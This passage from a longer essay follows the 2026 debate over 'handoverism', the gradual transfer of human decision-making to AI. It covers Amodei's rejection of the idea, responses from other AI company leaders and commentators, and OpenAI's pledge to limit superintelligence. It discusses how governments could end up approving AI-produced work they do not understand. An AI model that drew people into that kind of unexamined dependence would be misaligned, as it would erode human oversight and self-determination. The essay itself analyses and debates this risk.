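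Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished letting an AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

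The distinction is reasonable for one car or one drug. It is less clear when AIs do most of a government's research, write its budgets and advise its ministers, and the ministers could eventually approve everything without understanding it. Peter Gacs's story about the two military computers is about this kind of handover.

Some people didn't believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and found in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matched what Amodei had consistently said in public.

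Leaders of rival companies also rejected handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay" with it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". These statements are weak evidence of what they privately believe, because a company head who would welcome succession had good reason not to say so. Mills reported that some AI leaders feared that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash.

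Amodei accused his unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they were building. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, gave some support to that charge in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Roon wrote that it was "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that betting on AI had been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations ended up hastening AI's arrival whatever their original goals.

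OpenAI made its most specific commitment on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that keeping people in control was a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Sutton's third premise is that researchers won't accept such limits. OpenAI would have to stop at a limit while its competitors kept improving their models, or persuade them to stop too. Mowshowitz thought the only workable alternative to handover was not to build superintelligence at all.
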